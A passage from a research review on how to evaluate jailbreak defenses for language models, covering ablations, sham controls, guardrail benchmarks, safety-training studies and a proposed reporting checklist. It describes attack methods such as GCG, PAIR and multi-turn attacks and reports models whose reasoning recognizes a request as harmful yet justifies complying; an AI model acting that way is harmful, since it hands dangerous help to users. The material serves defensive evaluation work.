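Removing part of a jailbreak defense can also change the best settings for the rest. Suppose the two overlapping filters refuse 5% of harmless requests. Removing the second raises attack success from 18% to 20% but cuts over-refusal to 3%. The developer can then make the remaining filter stricter until over-refusal returns to 5%, which might lower attack success to 16%. An ablation without retuning would therefore make the second filter seem to lower attack success by 2 points, even though the retuned system does better without it. The result without retuning is still useful because it shows what would happen if the second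 filter suddenly failed.

Another approach is to forbid tuning for individual tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a competition track in which each training algorithm must use one set of settings on nine tasks. A tester could similarly require each defense to use the same settings for every model and attack. This rewards defenses that work without adjustment, but it can undervalue one that a company would tune before using.

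### Removing a part after training

A developer can switch off a filter without changing the model behind it. Removing the effect of safety training is harder, because researchers must either disable part of the finished network or train another one without it. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) warns that the two methods are not equivalent, because the rest of a finished network has adapted to the disabled part.

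*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compared removing blocks from a trained network with training a network without them. The networks label each position in a long sequence, such as a genome, and these blocks let them use information from more distant positions. On simulated genomes, removing the blocks after training reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as training without them. On real genomes, it reduced accuracy 16.1 times as much.

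The blocks also contained normalization layers, which rescale values using averages over the whole sequence and so pass on a summary of it. Deleting the blocks removed part of that summary. A network trained without the blocks could get the summary through its remaining normalization layers, so it lost much less. When the layers averaged over one position at a time, deleting the blocks after training and training without them gave nearly the same result.

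A jailbreak defense could have the same problem without any training. Suppose its first stage translates each request into English and checks it for harm, and a second filter reads the translation. Disabling the whole first stage would leave the second filter with untranslated text, which it may not classify correctly. The rise in attack success would then include the second filter's new failures, and a tester would overstate the harm check's value. To measure that check alone, the tester should turn it off but keep the translation.

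Ablation can also understate what a part does. As Tian notes, earlier research found that the remaining parts of a language model can compensate for a missing one.

### When is an ablation enough?

A developer deciding whether to drop one component of an otherwise fixed defense only needs to remove that component, retune the rest, and test the result. If the computation stays the same, this test also measures the component's effect on the model tested, though not on other models.

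To divide the credit between parts, a team needs to know whether they interact. With two parts, adding each one alone and removing each one from the full system covers all four combinations. With five parts, these tests cover 12 of the 32 combinations, counting the full system and the system with no parts. If a part's effect when added alone is very different from its effect in the full system, it interacts with other parts, and the team should test every combination of the parts involved. Similar effects suggest that a part doesn't interact with others, but they don't prove it, because interactions with different parts can cancel out.

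If the parts only overlap, each one helps less as the team adds others. A part's removal effect is then its smallest effect in any combination, and its addition effect is its largest, so the team can safely drop a part that achieves little on its own. This doesn't hold if the part might need another to work, as the policy needed the analysis.

If filters only flag requests, a tester can evaluate every combination of them with one set of attacks. The tester runs every filter on every request, even after one has flagged it, and records each verdict and how the model replies when nothing blocks the request. The tester can then work out which attacks would have succeeded against any subset of the filters. This works only for a fixed list of attacks, because an attacker who adapts would write different requests against one filter than against two.

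*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to run ablations under the same conditions and with the same random seeds as the main experiment, and to report confidence intervals. It warns that a part can help on average but do harm in unusual conditions, which an ablation under a single condition would miss. Tests of jailbreak defenses should therefore report ablation results for each attack separately. A filter that lowers average attack success by only 2 points might be the only part that stops a particular attack.

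## What has been found when real defenses were taken apart?

Researchers seldom test every combination of a real defense's components, but many hold the model fixed or change one thing at a time. In the best such comparison, safety training lowered attack success far more than switching to a larger model did. The evidence on filters is more mixed, and few studies check how much of a gain came from extra computation.

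### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Developers often follow deliberative alignment with reinforcement learning, so either the reasoning or the rewards could make a model safer. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its procedure. They built an open method called TARS and tested the reasoning and the rewards separately.

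The researchers started every version from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that does not reason before it answers. To make TARS, they first trained this model briefly on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and replies by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, rewarding harmless replies to harmful prompts and helpful replies to the others. One comparison model also learned to reason, but only by imitating more of DeepSeek-R1's examples. Another had reinforcement learning with the same rewards but never learned to reason. The researchers used the same prompts for each method and matched the amount of training computation.

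They also trained each version on five mixtures of prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful. More harmful prompts generally made a model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. TARS had the best trade-off between the two, so its advantage was not just a greater tendency to refuse. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than imitation with reasoning, so adding reinforcement learning to a model that reasons helped more than adding reasoning to one already trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison did not include imitation without reasoning, so it is unknown whether the effect of one depends on the other.

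This design rules out a stronger starting model, different prompts and extra training as explanations, but not extra computation when the model is in use. The TARS model wrote an average of 290 tokens of reasoning about requests for hate speech and 457 about requests for advice that needs an expert, while the model without reasoning wrote none. A sham control that reasoned for as long about something neutral would show whether length alone helps. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because the TARS model already separated attacks from harmless prompts more clearly in its internal state before it wrote any reasoning.

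The GCG attack was also not quite the same for models with and without reasoning. GCG's character strings are meant to make a model start its output with a harmful text. That output is the reply when a model doesn't reason, but for the models that do, Kim and colleagues targeted the reasoning because targeting the later reply would have taken too much computation. Sometimes the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning and then gave a safe final reply, and only the final reply counted. The results may therefore overstate how well reasoning protects against GCG.

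The results fit this concern. The model trained by imitation with reasoning resisted GCG better than the model trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, but it did worse against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. TARS did best against both attacks. When the reasoning had the right format, 94% of PAIR attacks failed against TARS, compared with 73% against the model trained by imitation.

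Model size cannot explain the result, since TARS also had a better trade-off than two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that used circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. The original versions of those two models were trained on the over-refusal test, so Kim and colleagues retrained them without it.

The method needs the harmless prompts. In an ablation that used only harmful prompts in reinforcement learning, the model's outputs became much shorter, and it began to refuse harmless requests too. A test that only counted successful attacks could have rated this version highly.

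### Safety training and model size

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, tested safety training on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models. They first examined why such models give harmful replies. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model's reasoning identified the request as harmful but then justified answering it, for example on the grounds that the user could be a student or that adding a warning would be enough.

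In the paper's main method, Safety Recomposition, the model rewrites its own faulty reasoning and then trains on the corrected version. No stronger teacher model writes the examples, so the model does not pick up a teacher's skill along with the safety training.

Their results for the smallest and largest models form a two-by-two test. The table gives average attack success on five safety benchmarks.

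| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Change from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety training | 41.7% | 39.8% | −1.9 points |
| With the safety training | 11.5% | 6.1% | −5.3 points |
| Change from the safety training | −30.3 points | −33.7 points | |

A team that moved from the untrained small model to the trained large one would report a drop of 35.6 points. Averaging the effects, as in any factorial test, attributes 32.0 of those points to the safety training and 3.6 to the larger model. The larger model therefore accounts for about a tenth of the drop, whereas the stronger model accounted for most of it in the invented 40%-to-14% example.

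The interaction is −3.4 points, so the training lowered attack success slightly more on the larger model. But each model wrote its own training examples, so the two models did not receive identical training. The larger model may have gained more because it wrote better corrections.

The gap in capability was also modest, with average scores on four tests of science, mathematics and programming of 81.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 85.8% for the 32-billion one. A bigger upgrade might have had a bigger effect. Still, attack success did not fall steadily with size even within this family, since it was lowest, at 36.3%, for the untrained 14-billion-parameter model. The failures that Mao and colleagues describe may explain why, because a model that recognizes a harmful request but fails to act on that recognition would not be made safer by understanding the request better.

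### What the safety training cost

Mao and colleagues also applied several other safety trainings to Qwen3-8B. One was R2D, which likewise teaches a model to reason about safety.

| Training | Average attack success | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 81.3% |
| SafeChain | 42.3% | 76.0% |
| STAR-1 | 16.2% | 79.6% |
| R2D | 13.5% | 61.4% |
| Safety Recomposition | 11.5% | 79.9% |
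| SafeKey | 9.4% | 73.5% |

R2D lowered average attack success from 41.72% to 13.47% but also lowered the average reasoning score from 81.28% to 61.43%. The model's score on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 77.5% to 47.9%, and its score on a programming test fell from 92.7% to 67.7%.

None of these methods raised the average reasoning score, so a gain in general reasoning cannot explain the lower attack success. A loss of ability does not explain the pattern well either, because R2D lowered the reasoning score the most but did not produce the safest model, and SafeChain lowered it by 5 points without making the model safer. Some of R2D's safety gain could still come from harmful answers that became too poor to count as successful attacks.

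Two other explanations are possible. The main comparison did not include harmless requests, so it cannot rule out that some of the trained models refuse more requests of all kinds. Mao and colleagues also trained each rival method on its own published dataset, so a difference between two methods may come from their data.

One of their ablations avoids the second problem. Safety Backtrack, a variant of their method, keeps the model's faulty reasoning, adds a self-check after it, and trains the model to produce only the self-check and the final reply. When the researchers also trained the model to produce the faulty reasoning, the success rate of the PAIR attack rose from 26.8% to 59.8%. The starting model's rate was 81.7%. Both versions used the same examples and starting model, so more than half of the protection against this attack came from the choice of which text to imitate, a detail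 that a list of a defense's main parts could easily leave out.

### Does a stronger teacher make a safer student?

In deliberative alignment, a student model's safety might come from its teacher's general skill. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this by pairing seven teachers with six students, using the same prompt source and filtering model for all of them.

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. Some students were less safe after training with a large teacher than with a smaller one. Students' general skill depended more clearly on the teacher than their safety did. If a teacher's skill were the main source of safety, students' safety and skill should have varied with the teacher in more similar ways.

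This is evidence against one explanation of why students differ, but it does not show that the safety policy caused their gains. Every teacher saw the policy, so the comparison does not measure how safe a student would become if it learned the same style of reasoning from a teacher that never saw it.

The training did make students safer than they had been. In a small test with PAIR, attack success fell from 68% to 18% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, but only from 88% to 68% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama student. Size may be one reason the larger student improved more, but the two also had different teachers and came from different model families.

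### Extra computation for each request

Some defenses use more computation on each request instead of changing the model's parameters. Pathmanathan and Huang developed one after noticing that their student models often gave both safe and unsafe replies to the same request. It generates eight replies and keeps the one for which the model's internal state is least like that of the student before safety training.

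Generating eight replies takes about eight times as much computation as generating one, and that extra computation alone could cause any gain. The researchers therefore also tried choosing one of the eight at random. The table shows how much each rule reduced attack success, as a share of the rate for a single reply. A negative number means attacks succeeded more often.

| Rule for choosing among eight replies | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
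|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% |
| The reply the model is most certain of | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% |
| The reply least like the original model | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |

Choosing at random, which works much like a sham guardrail, made almost no difference, so the gain came from the rule for choosing. Choosing by certainty was harmful, perhaps because these models are often confident in their unsafe replies.

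The rule may still work partly by favoring refusals. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The reduction in attack success rose to between 42% and 56% when the researchers picked the best layer of the network for each model and benchmark. They present those figures as an upper bound because a developer could not see the test results before choosing a layer.

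In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a model more structure for its reasoning instead of more replies to choose from. With their method, ALIGN3, the model first considers how to meet the user's requirements, then revises its approach for safety, and finally checks it against the full list of rules. They tested ALIGN3 on 1,500 prompts in five settings, including writing children's stories and planning trips.

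ALIGN3 raised the score of Qwen3-14B from 51.0% to 62.9% with few extra tokens. The prompt contained the same rules with and without ALIGN3, and the model's parameters did not change, so neither the text of the rules nor training can explain the difference.

But the score combines safety with the ability to follow instructions. An unsafe reply scores 0, and a safe reply scores

0.3 + 0.7b,

where b is the share of the other applicable requirements, such as those on format and content, that the reply meets. Suppose 70% of a model's replies are safe and each of them meets 60% of those requirements. The average score is

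0.70 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.60) = 0.504.

If the safe replies instead met 85% of the requirements, the score would rise to 0.627 with no change in safety. If the share of safe replies rose to 87% and nothing else changed, the score would be 0.626. Readers therefore cannot tell from the combined score whether a method made a model safer or just better at following instructions. Zhang and colleagues also report the two parts separately, and those figures are better for judging the safety effect.

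Changing the model could matter as much as using ALIGN3. GPT-5-chat scored 82.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 69.2%, a gap of 12.9 points, while ALIGN3 added 11.9 points to Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of GPT-5's success to its safe-completion training, so the gap between the GPT models does not reflect capability alone. Turning on Qwen3-14B's own thinking mode also helped, so a fair test of ALIGN3 needs a baseline with thinking mode already on.

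Giving models more computation without a safety rule has had less reliable effects, as shown by the mixed results of Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI and of Wu, Xiang and colleagues. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a review of research published up to June 2025, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded that leading reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable as other models. Comparisons between different models do not isolate the effect of reasoning, but they give little reason to expect reasoning alone to make models safe.

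### Do stronger models make better filters?

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general capability is the main source of good misuse detection, largely because GPT-4 outscored the best specialized filter, NeMo. Their score is

0.25 × (disguised harmful requests caught) + 0.25 × (undisguised harmful requests caught) + 0.5 × (1 − false alarm rate).

GPT-4 raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless requests and NeMo on 18.9%. That difference accounts for 0.087 of GPT-4's lead of 0.106, or more than four-fifths. The two systems caught similar shares of harmful requests. NeMo's false alarm rate was uncertain by about 14 points either way.

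The comparison changes both the model and the prompt, so many of the false alarms may have come from NeMo's elaborate prompt rather than its older model, GPT-3.5. Testing the two missing combinations, GPT-3.5 with the simple question and GPT-4 with NeMo's prompt, would help separate the effects of model and prompt.

The evidence against some other specialized filters is stronger. LLM Guard caught at most 3.3% of undisguised harmful requests in any category. In a post about the study, Mariaccia and colleagues explain that most of these products had learned to recognize the disguise and would flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it was written in a jailbreak template. A filter like that can do well on a test that contains only harmful jailbreaks.

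Letting three general models vote on each request raised the detection rate from 90% for the best single model to 94%. The trial used only 100 prompts, so the gain could easily be luck. Voting also tripled the number of model calls. Letting the best model vote three times would show whether any gain came from using different models or just from making more calls.

Waibl and colleagues used a larger and better controlled test. They disguised 720 requests in 13 ways. Because 100 of the requests were harmless, a filter that reacted only to the disguise would raise many false alarms. Every general model received the same prompt. On three of four datasets, the typical general model caught more jailbreaks than the typical specialized filter and raised fewer false alarms. On undisguised content, specialized filters ran about five times as fast as general models. Two specialized detectors were best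 at finding instructions planted by an attacker.

If general models lead on jailbreaks because they are more capable, a more capable model should also catch more jailbreaks than a weaker one from the same family. As noted earlier, this rarely happened. The design rules out differences in the prompt, but a developer may change its safety training from one model to the next, which could hide an effect of capability.

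In other comparisons of filters, some smaller models did better than larger ones. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 filters on 79,331 samples. A Qwen filter with 4 billion parameters caught the most unsafe content, 84.0%, while filters with 12 and 20 billion parameters missed up to 75%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found the same pattern within model families. ShieldGemma did better with 2 billion parameters than with 9 billion, and Llama Guard 3 did better with 1 billion than with 8 billion.

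By contrast, *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and concluded that both size and the underlying model matter. Filters built on Qwen models generally detected more than filters of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests filters that handle images and sound as well as text, larger models scored better overall.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. The smallest model in *Omni-UBench*, with 3 billion parameters, scored 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for handling harmless material, because it flagged so much of it. *TRACE* found that some filters had much higher recall than precision and others the reverse, so they differed greatly in how readily they flagged material. A small filter that beats a large one on recall may be set to flag more.

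This cannot explain every result. *TRACE* found that larger filters detected more, and caution alone may not account for the differences within the ShieldGemma and Llama Guard families. Filters from different developers also differ in training data and in the policy they apply. Harsh and colleagues tested OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, whose recall probably depends on the policy it is given. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train a small and a large filter on the same data and compare them at the same false alarm rate.

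Together, these studies support a narrower conclusion than Mariaccia and colleagues drew. Stronger models seem to help filters mainly by reducing false alarms. Fewer false alarms lead to lower attack success only if the developer then makes the filter stricter.

### Guardrails around a fixed model

Testing guardrails on the same model shows what each one adds. Wang and colleagues did this in *SoK*, their survey of guardrails, by testing nine guardrails on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against nine attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time with no guardrail, 13.5% with the best guardrail, GuardReasoner, and 30.3% with the worst, SmoothLLM.

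The researchers also recorded how many attacks got past each guardrail, whether or not the model then refused them. When Llama Guard checked incoming requests, it blocked about 30% of the attacks, but attack success fell by only 1 percentage point, to 22.7%, because Llama 3 would have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway. A buyer who saw only the 30% block rate would overestimate the guardrail's value for this model. If the buyer saw only the 22.7% success rate, they might credit the guardrail with the model's own refusals.

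GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It used the most memory of all the guardrails and added one of the longest delays. Its lead could come from its reasoning, its extra computation, its underlying model or its training data.

Attack success was 14.3% when the WildGuard filter checked requests and 15.8% when it checked replies. But when it checked requests, it blocked more than 10% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with fewer than 5% when it checked replies. Both setups used the same model, so the difference came from where the filter was placed and what text it received. Having the reply as input probably made harmless requests easier to identify.

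SmoothLLM, a defense that makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and compares the replies, has a poor average because of one attack. Against ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages, attack success rose from 22.7% without the defense to 89.3% with it. On the other eight attacks, the average was 23.8% without SmoothLLM and 23.0% with it. An increase so large on one attack might reflect a problem with how SmoothLLM handles conversations, which would be hidden if only the average were reported. No guardrail was reliable against attackers who adapted to it over several messages.

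Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated household, where GPT-4o planned a robot's actions. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of attacks caused the intended hazard, such as a fire. The best guardrails reduced this to about 20%.

Two guardrails worked less well when they received an image from the robot's camera along with the instruction. The share of attacks that caused a hazard rose from 19.7% to 32.4% with EMBGuard and from 20.1% to 28.6% with Llama Guard 3 Vision. Both also did worse with an image when they checked the robot's plan instead of the instruction. Nothing else about the guardrail or the robot changed, so the image must be responsible. The researchers suggest that it dilutes the signs of danger in the text.

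Even on a fixed system, hazards can fall by more than a guardrail's interventions could account for. RoboGuard intervened in 18.0% of attacks. If every intervention had prevented a hazard, the hazard rate would have fallen by 18.0 points, from 47.7% to 29.8%. The measured rate was 23.9%, so at least 5.9 points of the improvement must have another source. The hazard rate may have varied by chance from run to run, or installing RoboGuard may have changed how the robot planned. The researchers could check by running the robot with RoboGuard installed but unable to intervene.

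### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters built from language models. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about harmful and harmless content, and uses a language model to generate training examples from it. One filter checks the user's input, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

According to Anthropic figures cited by Mariaccia and colleagues, the classifiers lowered jailbreak success from 86% to under 5% in automated tests. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. The small rise in refusals makes it unlikely that the classifiers worked by blocking requests indiscriminately.

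These figures measure the total effect of adding the filters, but not how much of it came from the constitution, the number of training examples, the models inside the filters or the added computation. To see what the training added, researchers could ask a copy of the filter model that had not been trained as a filter whether each text is harmful. They could also train another copy on the same number of examples, written without the constitution, to see whether the constitution's rules mattered.

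Outside researchers have not been able to run such tests. Anthropic uses the classifiers and their successors around its own models and does not offer them separately, so neither Mariaccia and colleagues nor Waibl and colleagues could include them. This makes the largest reduction in attack success among the filters discussed here one of the hardest to analyze.

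## What should a report on a jailbreak defense contain?

Anthropic's published figures for its classifiers let readers judge the defense as a whole but not its separate parts. When a report has this problem, more detail and a few extra test conditions would usually fix it. How much a team needs to publish depends on what it wants to claim.

### Matching claims to evidence

The table sets out the least evidence that would support four common claims. It is a proposal, not an established rule.

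| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The package is safer than the old system | The total effect, plus a check that each successful attack does not do much more harm than before |
| The component helps | A matched control: the same model, attacks and judge, with and without the component |
| The help is specific to safety | The matched control, a sham guardrail and capability tests |
| The component will help other systems | The matched control on several underlying models |

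*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI biology assistants, gives an example of misplaced credit. Two setups that used Anthropic's Claude Opus passed a test of selectivity, meaning that they blocked hazardous requests more often than harmless ones. But when the researchers split up the result, the provider's own blocking accounted for +55.3 points, and the two downstream controllers accounted for −4.3 and 0.0. The registered plan had not included testing the provider's blocking alone, so the researchers discovered this only after they had the results.

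*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) is better designed to show where a safety gain comes from. It describes a guardrail for AI systems that search for information and write reports. As a matched control, the researchers ran five underlying models with and without the guardrail, using identical prompts and settings, and normally kept the same model (OpenAI's o4-mini) inside the guardrail. They also changed the model inside the guardrail while keeping the underlying one fixed, which shows how much the result depends on the guardrail's own capability. Showing that the guardrail helped safety specifically would also require testing a sham version of it.

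The last claim in the table is easy to get wrong. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared several defenses on the same models and included a no-defense baseline for each model. On Llama-3-8B, SafeDecoding cut the average number of harmful requests answered per dataset from 119 to 2. On Qwen2-7B, it raised that number from 13 to 78, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 17 to 151. Someone who had seen only the Llama results might have recommended SafeDecoding to Qwen users.

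### What existing rules cover

Medicine has used reporting checklists for decades, and they carry over well to jailbreak defenses, although their items need adapting. CONSORT, updated in 2025, covers randomized trials, and an extension covers factorial ones. TIDieR covers describing the treatment in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For a jailbreak defense, the item "who delivered the treatment" becomes the exact model version and settings.

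The STREAM standard covers reports on dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. It focuses mainly on what a model can do, so following it does not show which part of a defense produced the result.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts from the decision a developer has to make. It introduces *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the institute wrote with several collaborators. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, then uses a risk model to estimate from that effort how much real misuse the safeguards would prevent. The developer keeps measuring after release, for example by paying people who find new jailbreaks.

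The safety case also shows how to test some components separately. If a developer kept banning its testers' accounts, they would have less time to look for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. So in the main test, the system only tells testers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds a time penalty to their scores. A second test measures how large that penalty should be. Suppose an attacker needs 10 hours to find a jailbreak and would have lost two accounts along the way, and each ban costs 3 hours. The combined estimate is

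10 + 2 × 3 = 16 hours.

The penalty gives testers a reason to avoid bans, as real attackers would, so the main test still captures some of the interaction between bans and the other safeguards. But the aim is to estimate the risk from the whole system, and a developer could make a sound safety case without knowing whether its model or its filters contributed more to safety.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the AI safety research organization FAR.AI asks companies to test models before and after adding safeguards. It compared four models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with how often they complied with dangerous requests based on the same material.

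| Model | Hazardous chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Two older models, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, complied at similarly low rates, but o1 had much more knowledge, so a failure of its safeguards would have mattered more. Testing one model before and after mitigation rules out a model upgrade as the explanation for a gain. It doesn't show how much each of several safeguards contributed, or how much of a safeguard's effect came from its content rather than its computation.

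Yu and colleagues reviewed safety tests in general. Of the 210 benchmarks in their review, 170 covered only risks that the designers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts, and only 72 stated which risks they left out. Most gave point estimates without confidence intervals. Yu and colleagues recommend adding a section on blind spots and using more modest wording. If 14 of 100 attacks succeed in a test, 14% is the "observed frequency", not the probability that an attack in real use will succeed.

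*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attaches a "methodology stamp" to its scorecards. The stamp records whether the researchers registered their plan beforehand, whether the assessors were blinded, how well results agreed on cross-checking, and whether the researchers repeated the analysis under other reasonable choices. Tests of defenses could adopt the stamp unchanged, with little effort.

Companies' own rules can be looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient. The framework lists suitable tests, including how often attackers succeed with a given amount of resources, but does not explicitly commit OpenAI to running them.

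### The proposed checklist

The checklist below combines parts of the rules above with new items, because none of those rules was written to separate a safety component from a bundled capability gain. The last column shows whether each item is new or comes from those rules.

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Every difference between the systems compared, including model versions, prompts, training data and filters | Adapted from TIDieR |
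| Cost | Extra calls, tokens, delay and money per request | Proposal |
| Four-cell table | Attack success on both models, with and without the component | Adapted from the guidance on factorial trials |
| Matched computation | A sham or another control that uses as much computation | Proposal, based on placebo controls |
| Outcomes of attacks | Separate counts of safe responses, usable harmful help, failed attempts to help and unreadable output | Proposal, extending the three outcomes in PhoneSafety |
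| Over-refusal | The share of harmless requests refused, and a limit set in advance | Adapted from *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* |
| Capability | General scores, plus a test of whichever skill the defense most depends on | Extends *Mind the Mitigation Gap* |
| Judge | Its version, instructions and cutoff, and its error rate for each system | Proposal |
| Uncertainty | An interval for every effect, not just for every score | Adapted from CONSORT |
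| Attack effort | Tries, time and money, and how attackers could adapt | Adapted from the AI Security Institute |
| Unseen tests | Results on prompts and attacks that played no part in building the defense | Common practice in machine learning |
| Analysis plan | The main comparison, sample size and exclusions, fixed before testing | Adapted from CONSORT and *Safety Under Scaffolding* |
| Blind spots | Attacks, languages and kinds of harm that the test left out | From Yu and colleagues |

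The report should list every component between the user and the reply. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, point out that earlier jailbreak studies tested models alone and neglected the rest of the systems in which companies deploy them. Components that belong to someone else matter too, as the biology study found. A team that builds on a commercial model should log which requests the provider blocked before the team's own component could act.

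A report should include the cost of running the defense, because it has to run on every request, including harmless ones. A defense that stops a few more attacks but doubles the cost may be less worthwhile than its score suggests. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a roundup of recent research, a filter about as capable as the model it protects could double the cost of running the system. The roundup also reports that combining a full filter with probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state) reduced both cost and errors.

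Reports should describe their judges in more detail than they usually do. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 1,040 replies to GCG attacks and labeled 48 as successful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged three replies, none of them among the 48. The tool looks for toxic language, whereas most of the successful replies gave harmful instructions in ordinary wording. A team using that tool as its judge would have reported an attack success rate of 0.3% instead of 4.6%. Reports should also state the cutoff for success, which varies between judges. One judge in the study rated harm from 1 to 5 and counted a 3 as a success, while another averaged five safety ratings from 0 to 10 and counted anything below 5.

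Judges can also overestimate harm. FAR.AI's researchers saw the PAIR attack turn a question about faking symptoms to get amphetamines into a vague prompt about a fictional character seeking relief. The reply could do little harm, but the StrongREJECT judge gave it a high harmfulness score. A defense that reasonably allowed the reply would have lost a point.

Testing only one reply per prompt can hide a weakness. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a request that a model refused when it always chose the most likely next word. The researchers followed other likely continuations and found that harmful ones had a combined probability of 0.28. Two models can therefore have the same attack success rate but differ greatly in how much probability they give to harmful replies. Testers who can't inspect those probabilities can estimate them by sampling several replies per prompt.

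A report should give both the measured over-refusal rate and the limit set for it. When the biology study repeated its test on previously unused task items, the provider's blocking still distinguished hazardous requests from harmless ones. But the upper confidence bounds for the share of matched harmless requests blocked were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the study's limit of 20%. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, and to score the user's request separately from the model's response.

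### Why one combined score is not enough

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four measures into a safety score for readers who want a single number, and describes the drawbacks. Two of the four measures had a correlation of 0.996, so the score in effect counts attack success twice. Each measure is also scaled from the worst to the best of the twelve models tested, so adding a thirteenth model could change the scores of the others.

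A plain average can also mislead. In the comparison that included SafeDecoding, the average over all datasets covered three harmful datasets and four harmless ones. For Llama-2-7B, it was 20.0 errors per dataset with no defense and 27.4 with a defense called SafeInfer, which makes SafeInfer look worse than no defense. The separate figures are more informative because they show that SafeInfer reduced harmful answers from 37 per dataset to zero but raised refusals of harmless requests from 7 to 48. Whether that is a good trade depends on who is using the model.

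An index can still help a buyer choose between finished products by comparing their total effects. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces one that combines four public tests with a new test of common attacks, and scores models higher for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The article also examines refusals by the model separately from refusals by the API, the service through which customers reach the model. A team making a claim about one component has to publish the separate results.

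Results for each prompt are better still. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate a system's robustness from the difficulty of the prompt and the language. It analyzes 1.9 million replies from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Of these configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English, even though attackers often turn to languages with little training data because they assume safety training is weaker there. An overall success rate would not have shown this difference between languages.

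### A specimen report

The hypothetical team with the 40%-to-14% result could fill in the checklist this way. It tests five systems on the same 400 harmful prompts, none of which it used while building the defense. It also sends each system 1,000 harmless requests. The component has the model first analyze each request against a written policy. The sham version replaces that policy with a spelling guide of the same length. The team decides in advance that its main comparison will be the stronger model with and without the component, and it sets an 8% limit on over-refusal.

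| | Older model | Older model with component | Stronger model | Stronger model with sham | Stronger model with component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable harmful help | 40% | 32% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Refusal or other safe response | 44% | 54% | 74% | 77% | 81% |
| Failed attempt to help | 13% | 11% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Unreadable output | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Usable harmful help within ten tries | 71% | 64% | 49% | 45% | 41% |
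| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Science exam score | 62% | 61% | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Average tokens per request | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 980 | 1,000 |

The original announcement correctly said that over-refusal had not risen, since it was 6% for both the old system and the package. The full table shows that the stronger model had lowered it to 4% and the component raised it back to 6%. A before-and-after comparison can hide a component's drawbacks in the same way that it exaggerates its benefits.

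The next table gives the effects on attack success for a single try. The intervals assume a correlation of 0.4 between the results of any two systems on the same prompts.

| Comparison | Change in attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole package against the old system | −26 points | −30.6 to −21.4 |
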